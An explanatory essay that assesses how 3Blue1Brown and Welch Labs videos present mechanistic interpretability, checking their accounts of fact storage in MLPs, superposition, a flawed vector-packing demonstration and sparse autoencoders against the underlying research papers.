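# How machine learning explainer channels present interpretability research and the opacity of AI models

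## Which videos explain the inside of AI models, and what does a viewer need to know first?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its results mostly appear in long technical papers, but since 2024 two YouTube channels, 3Blue1Brown and Welch Labs, have turned some of those papers into animated videos for people with no training in the field. Five of the videos cover most of the field's central ideas, from how a language model might store a fact to a small network that researchers say they understand.

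GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, consists of 175 billion numbers and fairly short instructions for multiplying and adding them. Printed at 5,000 numbers to a page, it would fill 35 million pages, and nobody could tell from reading them why the model gave one answer and not another. Interpretability research starts from this problem. In ordinary software, by contrast, a feature is there because a programmer wrote it, such as the option to leave a tip in a food delivery app. That example comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who calls generative AI "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software".

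People often call AI a black box, which combines two claims that Henry (2026) separates in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*: that we cannot look inside, and that we have not finished understanding what we see. Someone who uses a model over the internet only sends and receives text, so they cannot look inside, but anyone who has the weights can look at everything. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 nerve cells biologists mapped completely in the 1980s and whose behaviour they still argue about. Henry writes on a personal blog and is not a full-time researcher, but the distinction is sound. The second claim describes the opacity that matters for these videos. People can read a model's weights and activity in full but have not yet explained what they do.

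### What goes on inside a model

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. The fixed numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Parameters include the weights and a few fixed numbers that the network adds. Training sets the weights, so nobody picks them by hand. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

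A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers it computes between input and output, called activations, change with each input. An activation vector is a list of these numbers at one point in the model's processing. A vector with two entries can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. GPT-3's activation vectors have 12,288 entries, too many to picture, but two of them can still point the same way, point in opposite directions, or be at right angles.

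Modern language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. In the 3Blue1Brown video *How might LLMs store facts*, Grant Sanderson, who runs the channel, gives a two-minute refresher on how one works. The steps are these:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model swaps each token for a vector.
3. The vectors pass through two kinds of block in alternation, attention blocks and multilayer perceptrons. GPT-3 has 96 of each.
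4. From the last vector the model computes a prediction of the token that comes next.

Attention blocks move information between positions in the text. In "the river bank", an attention block can carry information about the river to the vector for "bank", so that the vector represents a riverbank rather than a financial bank. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each vector separately. Its arithmetic is simple enough to give in full, and *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the official text version of the video, goes through it slowly.

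Call the incoming vector x. The block holds a long row of weights, w, for each of its neurons. It multiplies every entry of x by the matching entry of w and adds up the products, an operation that mathematicians write as w · x and call the dot product. It then adds a fixed number b, the bias. If the result is negative, the block replaces it with zero. So the value of one neuron is

n = max(0, w · x + b).

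Take a toy case with two entries, where w is (1, −1) and b is −0.5. The input (2, 1) gives 2 − 1 − 0.5, so the neuron's value is 0.5. The input (1, 2) gives −1.5, which becomes 0, and the neuron is inactive. Each neuron also has a second list of weights, c, as long as x itself. The block multiplies c by the neuron's value, does the same for all the other neurons, and adds everything to the vector that came in:

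output = x + n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + …

plus one more bias, which Sanderson tells viewers they can ignore. An inactive neuron adds nothing. An active one pushes the vector in the direction of its own c.

A neuron in a transformer is therefore one number inside a layer, taken after the step that removes negative values. It has little in common with a brain cell. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each MLP, four times the length of its vectors, and about 4.7 million in the whole model. It recomputes all of them for each token. The MLPs hold about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion weights, which is one reason interpretability researchers spend so much time on them.

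The "x +" at the front of the formula means that both kinds of block add to the vector they receive rather than replace it. Each token therefore has one running vector that accumulates additions through all the model's layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) examines the residual stream, and according to a viewer's notes on the video, its example is Google's Gemma, a model with 26 layers. A researcher can copy out the residual stream after any layer, but because it is a sum, it does not show on its own what was added to produce it.

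Researchers hope to find features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in the space of activation vectors. In Sanderson's example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the difference to "uncle" gives a vector very close to "aunt", so the difference seems to encode gender whatever the starting word. TDWI (2026), a training organisation for people who work with data, mentions directions for royalty, negative sentiment and code syntax. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, the same operation that a neuron performs with its row of weights.

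Each neuron measures one direction, but Sanderson tells viewers that, on the evidence, neurons "very rarely represent a single clean feature", so researchers can't simply label them one by one. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The best-known tool for separating these features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the first one's activity.

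### The videos and their makers

Grant Sanderson's 3Blue1Brown, the larger channel, had over 6 million subscribers in April 2024. That month, in *Attention in transformers, visually explained*, Willison (2024) called its lesson on attention by far the clearest explanation of the subject anywhere. *How might LLMs store facts* followed that lesson as chapter 7 of a series on deep learning. Class Central, a directory of online courses, lists it as study material.

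Stephen Welch's channel, Welch Labs, taught neural networks before the recent interest in chatbots, in a seven-part series called *Neural Networks Demystified*. It also has videos on Kepler's planets, logarithms and imaginary numbers. Four of its videos concern the opacity of AI or the laws that govern its performance. Welch Labs' *The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]* (2024) is about the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the present AI boom. *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* (2024) covers scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. *The Dark Matter of AI* came next and covers sparse autoencoders and what they leave unexplained. A year later, *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) explained a small network that learns to add numbers the way a clock does.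 The video ends with a short section on a full-size Anthropic model.

| Video | Channel | Published | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The moment we stopped understanding AI* | Welch Labs | 1 July 2024 | 17:38 | AlexNet and what its layers respond to |
| *How might LLMs store facts* | 3Blue1Brown | 31 August 2024 | about 22:30 | MLPs, neurons, superposition |
| *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* | Welch Labs | September 2024 | 24:07 | Scaling laws |
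| *The Dark Matter of AI* | Welch Labs | 23 December 2024 | 24:09 | Sparse autoencoders, steering |
| *The most complex model we actually understand* | Welch Labs | 20 December 2025 | over 34 minutes | A network that does clock arithmetic |

Later videos mostly cover neighbouring subjects. Welch Labs went on to explain the perceptron, an early ancestor of today's networks, and a change that the Chinese company DeepSeek made to the transformer. In July 2025 Welch made a 37-minute guest video on image generation for 3Blue1Brown while Sanderson was on paternity leave (RDCO, *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*, 2026). *Nine Billion Knobs* (Sargent, 2026), an episode from 8 October, now presents the printout puzzle for beginners. The host opens a model's file and finds billions of numbers used only to guess the next piece of text.

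### Who helped, and who paid

Both makers talked to researchers. Sanderson says in the video that its layout came out of a conversation with Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In the description of the December 2025 video, Welch also thanks Nanda, and he thanks Emmanuel Ameisen and Wes Gurnee for discussing their work on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku. Ameisen is a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team (O'Reilly, 2026, *What AI Can Teach Us About Being Human*).

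This help makes crude errors less likely, but it also means that the videos are not independent of the research they describe or of each other. Nanda talked to both makers and led the paper at the centre of the December 2025 video. Nanda also co-wrote Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a public set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models that appear in *The Dark Matter of AI*. Three of the five videos therefore include material that Nanda contributed to, and where they agree, it may only be because they drew on the same researcher.

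Welch gives sceptical viewers material to check. The scaling-laws video comes with 21 references, and the AlexNet video's reference list marks its figures for the size of GPT-4 as speculative. For the December 2025 video, Welch published the code, said which of Nanda's notebooks it builds on, and disclosed failing to reach the OpenAI team for comment on how it made its discovery. The technical notes also say that Welch's own experiments favoured a different answer from the one in Nanda's paper about where in the network a multiplication happens.

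The videos are funded in different ways. KiwiCo, which sells science kits for children, sponsored Welch Labs' AlexNet video, and Brilliant, which sells online courses, sponsored its video on scaling laws. Welch Labs also sells posters and books and has paying supporters on Patreon. Its video descriptions listed 15 of these supporters in July 2024 and more than 120 in December 2025. The December 2025 video also has a chapter of about 40 seconds for Welch's new book on AI. 3Blue1Brown's lesson page has no sponsor's message, only a very long list of supporters, and at least four names on it also appear among Welch's patrons.

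KiwiCo and Brilliant do not build AI models, so Welch is under no obvious pressure to flatter the companies that do. If money influences his videos, it is more likely to affect the titles. His channel earns part of its income from sponsors and sales, so it needs clicks, and "we don't know why" gets more of them than "a power law with an unexplained exponent".

### Two tests

Accuracy is easier to test. One can check each claim against the papers the maker relied on and ask whether it was right when the video came out. If it was not strictly right, it matters whether the maker said so. *How might LLMs store facts* has one inaccuracy that Sanderson discloses in the video and one that he doesn't. He explains neurons with the function that cuts off negative values, then says that real models often use a smoother version and that the simple one is cleaner for teaching. This simplification does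 no harm. Near the end, a demonstration of fitting many nearly perpendicular directions into a small space was wrong because of a mistake in the code. The text version on Sanderson's website explains the mistake, but someone who watches only the video will come away believing the result.

Sanderson was right in August 2024 to call a full understanding of how models store facts an unsolved problem, but later research can make a statement like that outdated. It would be unfair to mark down a 2024 video for missing a 2026 result, but people still watch the 2024 videos and should know which parts are out of date.

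Framing is harder to judge. An accurate video can still leave viewers alarmed, curious or reassured, depending on whether it presents opacity as a danger, a scientific puzzle or a problem researchers have solved. These attitudes are easy to find outside the videos. Amodei's essay has a section headed "The Dangers of Ignorance", while Henry calls being not fully understood "a very ordinary condition in a young field". A video's framing shows in what the narrator says, how the video ends and what its title is, though the title can conflict with the rest. One commenter on the AlexNet video praised the content but objected to the title. The commenter wrote that nobody stopped understanding AI in 2012, since the older hand-built systems were no simpler to understand, and that the video itself shows people getting better at understanding AI ever since.

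## Does 3Blue1Brown explain correctly how a model stores facts?

Sanderson builds *How might LLMs store facts* around one example. A language model given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" will usually continue with "basketball", so its weights must somehow connect the man with the sport. The video works through one way an MLP could make that connection. The arithmetic is correct, and Sanderson repeatedly calls the example a toy. But he doesn't mention that the researchers whose work prompted the video had already tested and rejected a more realistic version of the same mechanism. A faulty demonstration near the end also appears to show something mathematically impossible.

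### One neuron for one name

Sanderson and Sun begin by assuming that the model's activation space has three nearly perpendicular directions: M for the first name Michael, J for the surname Jordan, and a third for basketball. They assume that an activation vector E has a dot product of 1 with M if it represents a person called Michael, and of 0 or less if it doesn't. The same goes for J and Jordan. Because "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, they also assume that an earlier attention block has copied the first name into the vector for "Jordan".

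Now suppose that one neuron's row of weights happens to equal M + J. Then

(M + J) · E = M · E + J · E,

which is 2 for Michael Jordan and at most 1 for anyone else. A bias of −1 lowers these values to 1 and at most 0. The cut-off at zero, which engineers call a rectified linear unit or ReLU, then leaves a clean yes or no.

| Name | M · E | J · E | Sum | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
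| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The bias and the ReLU make the neuron work as an AND gate, active only if both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. Without them, the vector for Michael Phelps would activate the neuron half as strongly as the vector for Michael Jordan, and the block would add half as much of the basketball direction to it, even though Phelps is a swimmer.

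In the example, the neuron's second list of weights is a column of the block's second matrix. This column equals the basketball direction, so the block adds that direction only to the vector for Michael Jordan. Sanderson and Sun suggest that training could also put other things associated with Jordan into the column, such as the Chicago Bulls and the number 23.

The test doesn't work for every input. Sanderson asks viewers to ignore what a dot product above 1 might mean, but a vector with 2 along M and 0 along J would also pass. This is a reasonable omission for a lesson, and the rest of the arithmetic is correct.

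The video then derives GPT-3's 116 billion MLP weights from the same two matrices. Each matrix has 12,288 × 49,152 entries, or 604 million, and the model has 96 such pairs. But GPT-3 has only 4.7 million MLP neurons. If each neuron recognised one name, the model could recognise at most 4.7 million names and would have no neurons left for anything else. The DeepMind researchers guess that GPT-3 knows more facts than it has neurons. If they are right, it can't use a separate neuron for each fact.

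### What Google DeepMind found when it looked

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts published on 23 December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out to explain, neuron by neuron, how a real model looks up a fact. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model far smaller than GPT-3, because it was the smallest one that could name the sport for a large number of athletes. The prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. An example about golf preceded each prompt to avoid favouring any of the three sports. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

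Their main method was ablation. A researcher overwrites the output of one part of the model, either with its average value or with its output on a different prompt, and measures how much the answer suffers. In this way Google DeepMind boiled the computation down to three steps:

1. The first two attention layers copy the first name to the position of the surname.
2. Five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6 counting from zero, turn the combined names into a vector that contains the sport as a direction.
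3. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 does most of this.

The simplified version works well. When the team replaced everything in step 3 with a single linear readout, it still gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes, while a random guess would be right a third of the time. Accuracy was still up to 94% when the team removed the rest of the prompt and all attention from layer 2 onwards, or 85% if the MLPs stopped at layer 6.

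So far, these findings support the video. Attention brings the two names together, MLPs add the sport, and the sport ends up as a direction that later parts of the model can read. An earlier paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), also agrees with this account. It traced how information about a question's subject travels through a model to the answer.

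The team wanted to know what happens inside step 2 but mostly failed to find out. Google DeepMind's third post gives the neuron that Sanderson later animated, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), as the simplest way to build an AND. Using one such neuron per athlete would involve no superposition, so the team tested a version that needs fewer neurons, in which each neuron serves many athletes and each athlete relies on many neurons. A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will also respond to a Tim Jordan. But each neuron would serve a different set of athletes, so these errors would average out and the correct sport would score highest.

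If that were true, each neuron would map the names directly to the sport, and the MLP layers wouldn't depend on one another's output. To check, the researchers cut the connections between pairs of layers. Performance fell significantly, most of all when they cut the paths starting at layer 2.

They then ablated the neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model had learned. A neuron's importance for one fact was almost uncorrelated with its importance for another, whereas a neuron that recognises Jordan should matter equally for all nine. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft (1984) and an Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both are years. This is direct evidence against a single column that stores basketball, the Bulls and the number 23 together, though the team cautions that a model may compensate for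 a missing neuron in ways that make such tests hard to interpret.

The third experiment tested where the model computes the AND. The measure was a neuron's value for Michael Jordan, minus its average for other Jordans and its average for other Michaels, plus its average for everyone else. It equals 0 for a plain sum of the two names and 1 for an AND. In Sanderson's neuron, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 before the ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so that one neuron computes the whole AND. In Pythia, the neurons that pass the sport on to the head in layer 16 accounted for a median of only about 23% of the total effect across athletes. Earlier layers had already computed much of the AND. The team liked this experiment but did not want to rely on it too heavily because it had required many subjective choices.

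The researchers also considered a two-stage mechanism they called hash and lookup. Early layers would scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, and later layers would map the codes to sports. In its pure form, this mechanism would make the sport impossible to read from the early layers. But a simple classifier identified the sport correctly about half the time from the raw names alone, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker form of the idea may be true, but they found it extremely hard to falsify.

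The team did find one neuron with an obvious role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. In a random pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, its value is higher for the baseball player about 89% of the time. When the team replaced its value with an average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron is polysemantic, because on Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

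The Google DeepMind team essentially gave up on a full explanation after six or seven person-months. It thinks the task itself may be the reason, and the fourth post is about what sort of explanation is possible for pure memorisation. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. A network that has to memorise each case separately may have no intermediate steps that a person could name, in which case there would be no simple explanation for a video to present.

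Sanderson's summary is accurate but mild. He calls the problem unsolved, credits the team with "interesting partial results", and says his example shows how a block could store a fact "at least in principle". He also makes clear that the meaning of the directions is uncertain, although it is a mathematical fact that each neuron measures alignment with a direction and adds its own column.

He later says that a feature might show up as a combination of neurons rather than a single one. A viewer could easily conclude that real models use the method from the Michael Jordan example with more neurons, which is very close to the version Google DeepMind tested and rejected. One more sentence in the video would have prevented this misunderstanding. Viewers who look up the research will find the negative result, where the team has added a greeting for readers who arrive from 3Blue1Brown.

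Sanderson also tells viewers that facts "seem to live inside" MLPs, which is less settled than his example suggests. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reassess the wider thesis that models recall facts through MLP weights much as a computer looks up a stored value by its key. Much of the support for this thesis comes from experiments in which researchers edit an MLP and the model then gives a different answer. These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because an edit can add a new fact that overrides the old one without changing the place where the old one was stored. In the DeepMind study, the MLPs also needed attention heads to assemble the name and retrieve the answer.

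### More directions than dimensions

If features have perpendicular directions, changing one doesn't affect the readings of the others, but a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another. Superposition therefore needs directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Many more of these may fit, though changing one feature then slightly affects the readings of others.

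The cosine of the angle between two features' directions measures how much one feature disturbs the reading of the other. For vectors of length 1, it equals their dot product. The cosine is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.017 at 89 degrees and 0.087 at 85 degrees, so a feature at full strength adds a false signal of 1.7% to the other's reading at 89 degrees and 8.7% at 85 degrees. In the video, Sanderson allows angles between 89 and 91 degrees.

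He then appeals to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984 about squeezing points into fewer dimensions. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, states it as follows. Take any k points, in a space of any size, and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If

n > 8 ln(k) / ε²,

then some linear map carries the points into n dimensions and changes every squared distance between them by a factor of no less than 1 − ε and no more than 1 + ε. If the points are the tips of perpendicular axes, plus the origin, the result is a set of nearly perpendicular vectors. Turned around, the formula allows for about e^(nε²/8) points, a number that grows exponentially with n. Sanderson's statement of the consequence is therefore correct.

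But ε² / 8 is tiny, so the guaranteed number of vectors stays small until there are very many dimensions. Luisto works out that in 768 dimensions, a common size for small language models, the lemma guarantees only 13 vectors even if cosines up to a third are allowed, far fewer than the 768 perpendicular axes. With a stricter limit of 0.1, the lemma guarantees more vectors than there are axes only from tens of thousands of dimensions upwards. It would need close to a million dimensions to guarantee 10,000 vectors within 1 degree of perpendicular, though 10,000 dimensions already have 10,000 perpendicular axes. The lemma proves that the number eventually grows very fast, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many directions fit into a particular model.

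Sanderson also leaves out sparsity, the condition that makes superposition workable. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as Michael Jordan is absent from most sentences. Anthropic's researchers studied its effect in 2022 with toy models of superposition, small networks that they trained on artificial data. In the simplest case a network has to squeeze five feature values, x, into two numbers and then recover them:

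h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the five feature directions, which one can draw as arrows on paper. The researchers weight errors on some features more heavily than on others when they score the network.

When all the features were present all the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. Each feature in a pair produces a negative false signal for the other, which the ReLU removes. At 90% absence, the network kept all five features and arranged them as a pentagon.

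The pentagon shows why sparsity matters so much. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while arrows two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, the network outputs 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, the sum of their arrows points exactly at feature 2. The network then outputs 0.19 for each of the two features that are present and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, so only feature 2 remains after the bias and ReLU.

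So the pentagon works as long as features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, that rises to 81%, and the arrangement no longer works.

Large models have thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, but the overlaps still add up. If feature directions are 85 degrees apart, twelve active features that all lean toward an absent feature's direction can produce a full-strength reading of it. Usually the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. The video says that a model can store "many, many more ideas" than it has dimensions, but not that one vector can carry only some of them at the same time.

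The toy networks show that training can produce superposition, but they don't show that large language models rely on it. The best evidence that large language models do comes from sparse autoencoders, a term Sanderson suggests viewers search for. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that not every feature is a single direction, because some need several dimensions and do not break down into simpler one-dimensional parts.

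### The demonstration that could not have worked

To show how many nearly perpendicular vectors can fit in a space, Sanderson runs a short program. It creates 10,000 random vectors with 100 entries each and plots the angles between all pairs. The angles already cluster around 90 degrees. The program then adjusts the vectors over many steps to make them closer to perpendicular and plots the angles again. Sanderson says that they all now "sit inside this narrow range between 89 and 91 degrees".

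No program could achieve that. Give all the vectors length 1 and write the dot product of every vector with every other into a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The proof uses the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how strongly it stretches space in different directions. It takes four steps:

1. Because the vectors have only 100 dimensions, at most 100 of the eigenvalues differ from zero.
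2. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, so this sum is 10,000.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when the shares are equal. Here that means 100 shares of 100, so the squares add up to at least 1,000,000.
4. The diagonal accounts for 10,000 of this. The other 99,990,000 entries must supply at least 990,000, which is an average of 0.0099 each.

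For N vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs is therefore at least

(N − d) / (d(N − 1)).

If every angle in the plot lay between 89 and 91 degrees, no squared cosine could exceed 0.0003, which is less than a thirtieth of the minimum the inequality allows. By the same inequality, at most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions can all be within 1 degree of perpendicular to each other, three more than the number of dimensions. In any set of 10,000 vectors in that space, at least one pair must be 5.7 degrees or more from perpendicular.

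The simplest arrangement that would produce the plot has 100 perpendicular axes with 100 copies of a vector on each. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of vectors, 495,000 are copies on the same axis, at an angle of 0 degrees. The other 99% are at exactly 90 degrees. A histogram would have a spike in the middle and a bar a hundredth as tall at the far edge, which is easy to miss and disappears when someone zooms in on the spike. The average squared cosine is 0.0099, exactly the minimum possible, so a program that minimizes it can't improve on this arrangement.

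Sanderson and Sun explain on the lesson page that something like this had happened. They say a few pairs had shot out to dot products near 1 or −1 and were "hiding in the wings of the plot", because the cost function, the quantity that the program tries to reduce, barely penalized them. But if all the other pairs are within 1 degree of perpendicular, there must be at least 480,000 of these exceptions. A cost function that adds up the absolute values of the dot products would average about 0.08 per pair for random vectors and 0.01 for the piles of copies, so reducing it would push the vectors into piles. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) avoids this by raising each dot product to a power between 40 and 60, so that a single pair with a dot product of 1 adds more to the total than millions of pairs at 0.1.

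The correction has small flaws. Sanderson writes that he thinks it impossible to fit 100,000 such vectors into 100 dimensions, but the demonstration used 10,000, and the impossibility can be proved. The lesson text now also gives the range of angles as 85 to 95 degrees, instead of the 89 to 91 in the narration. The wider range is sensible for large models, but the demonstration would still have failed with it, because 100 dimensions can fit at most 412 vectors with those angles between them.

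A viewer called Nick Yoder sent in some calculations, which the lesson page reports:

- Between 89 and 91 degrees, nothing interesting happens below about 250,000 dimensions.
- At 85 degrees, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions hold well over 40 billion vectors and probably more than 10¹⁷.
- At 85 degrees, 116,000 dimensions hold more than 10¹⁰⁰ vectors and probably more than 10¹⁶⁰.

A commenter on lawrenceyan's Hacker News thread *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions* complained that Yoder's later article on the subject ignores the existing mathematics of packing points on spheres and seems to extrapolate absurdly far from small experiments. The complaint may be fair, but the figure for GPT-3 doesn't depend on the extrapolation. Suppose one chooses directions one at a time, and each choice rules out every direction less than 85 or more than 95 degrees away from it. In 12,288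 dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so each choice excludes only about 4 parts in 10²² of the space. One can therefore choose more than 10²¹ vectors, which means Yoder's estimate is, if anything, low.

The threshold of 250,000 dimensions looks too high. By the same argument, a space with about 61,000 dimensions can already hold more vectors than it has dimensions, with every pair within 1 degree of perpendicular. Choosing the vectors carefully lowers the threshold further. In 4,096 dimensions, one can add to the axes another 4,096 vectors that are perpendicular to each other and whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. Each of these is 0.9 degrees away from perpendicular to every axis, so the total doubles to 8,192.

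A simple experiment also shows that high-dimensional spaces can hold many nearly perpendicular vectors. After watching one of Sanderson's videos, a blogger at Morning Coffee generated 100,000 random vectors in 12,000 dimensions without optimising them, and the closest pair was still 86.75 degrees apart. The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of vectors. According to an estimate in *How much superposition is there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere with each other far less than 100,000 concepts in 768 dimensions.

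Sanderson's broader point therefore still holds. A space as large as GPT-3's has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, if "nearly" means within about 5 degrees. But he was wrong about where the effect sets in, and someone who believes his demonstration will think that 100 dimensions are plenty and that a 1-degree tolerance is easy to meet.

It is much harder to say how much of this room a trained model uses. Guha tried to estimate the room in Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 4,096 dimensions. The vectors for its 32,000 tokens suggested that it tolerates overlap up to a cosine of about 0.06, or an angle of 86.3 degrees. With that tolerance, the usual form of the lemma gives 8 directions and a version with a better constant gives 277, both far too few for a model with 32,000 token vectors. A formula that Guha fitted to optimised sets of vectors gives about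 40 million. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest of those sets had 32,000 vectors, and small changes in the tolerance change the result by orders of magnitude. Guha also stresses that having room for features does not prove that the model has learned them. For the same reason, Sanderson's suggestion that superposition might partly explain why bigger models perform better remains a conjecture.

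The narration still presents the plot as genuine, and the correction comes near the end of the lesson page, where viewers of the video have little reason to look. *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, a page of study notes that links to this part of the video, repeats the error. It describes the lemma correctly but also lists the optimisation that nudges vectors to between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

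## How does Welch Labs explain sparse autoencoders, and what did the papers report?

A language model may store its features as nearly perpendicular directions, but these aren't labeled in the weights, so researchers have to find them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, the subject of Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI* (2024).

The video seems to have no public transcript. The fullest written record is a viewer's eight time-stamped notes, which stop at 9:05 of the 24-minute video. They show what Welch covers up to that point and in what order, but not his wording or how the video ends.

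### From Gemma to superposition

The first note, at 1:26, is about the term "dark matter". Welch then turns to the residual stream of Google's Gemma. The number of layers in the notes matches Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in its family. It is a good example because Google DeepMind has published sparse autoencoders for every layer, and viewers can look through the features in an online demonstration.

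Instruction tuning then trains a base model, which only continues text, to answer questions as an assistant. AI companies do this with example conversations and feedback from human raters. An autoencoder that describes the base model might not describe the resulting assistant. Google DeepMind trained nearly all of its autoencoders on base models, then tested some of them on text that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had written. These autoencoders disturbed the model's predictions almost as little as ones trained on the tuned model, though they rebuilt its activation vectors less accurately. The team guesses that tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that hardly affect the next word.

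At 3:04 the notes credit Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, with popularising mechanistic interpretability. Three minutes later they cover polysemantic neurons. One note contrasts language models with image models, whose neurons supposedly detect faces or cars cleanly. A note 18 seconds later describes this as a difference of degree, which is more accurate because image models also have polysemantic neurons, including a well-known one that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The video then explains polysemantic neurons as a result of superposition, credits Anthropic's 2022 work for this explanation, and introduces sparse autoencoders just before the seven-minute mark.

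### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers. It computes each one as an MLP neuron would, with its own weights e and bias b:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the list. Each entry has a direction d, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the entries:

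x′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a,

where a is a fixed vector. The directions together form the dictionary, and there are many more of them than x has numbers. Researchers hope that each one matches a feature of the model.

Rebuilding x is not enough to make that happen. With more directions than dimensions, there are endless ways to add them up to the same vector, and most would mean nothing to a person. So training also has to keep most entries at zero. The original method does this with a penalty:

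loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the active entries, and researchers choose λ to set its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies each entry in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making its entries tiny and its directions long, without becoming any sparser.

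Here is an example with invented numbers. The activation vector has two entries and the dictionary has three directions, each of length 1: (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for San Francisco and (0.6, 0.8) for the Golden Gate Bridge. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the vector (3, 4). λ is 0.2 and a is zero.

| Active entries | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
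| Bridges 3, San Francisco 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Golden Gate Bridge 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Golden Gate Bridge 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

An encoder with rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (2, 2) and biases 0, 0 and −9.1 gives −1, −2 and 4.9 for this vector. The cut-off removes the two negative values and leaves the third line of the table. The same encoder activates only "bridges" for the vector (3, 0) and only "San Francisco" for (0, 4).

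The last line of the table has the lowest loss, even though its reconstruction is worse than that of the line above, because smaller entries reduce the penalty. Researchers call this known problem shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms their autoencoders.

The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that the penalty favours one combined entry for the Golden Gate Bridge over separate entries for "bridges" and "San Francisco". It does so even though the two separate entries together rebuild the vector perfectly and may well match how the model represents the bridge. Google DeepMind considers it plausible that large dictionaries fill up with frequent combinations of this kind instead of new features. If so, a dictionary entry doesn't prove that the model itself represents the thing as a unit.

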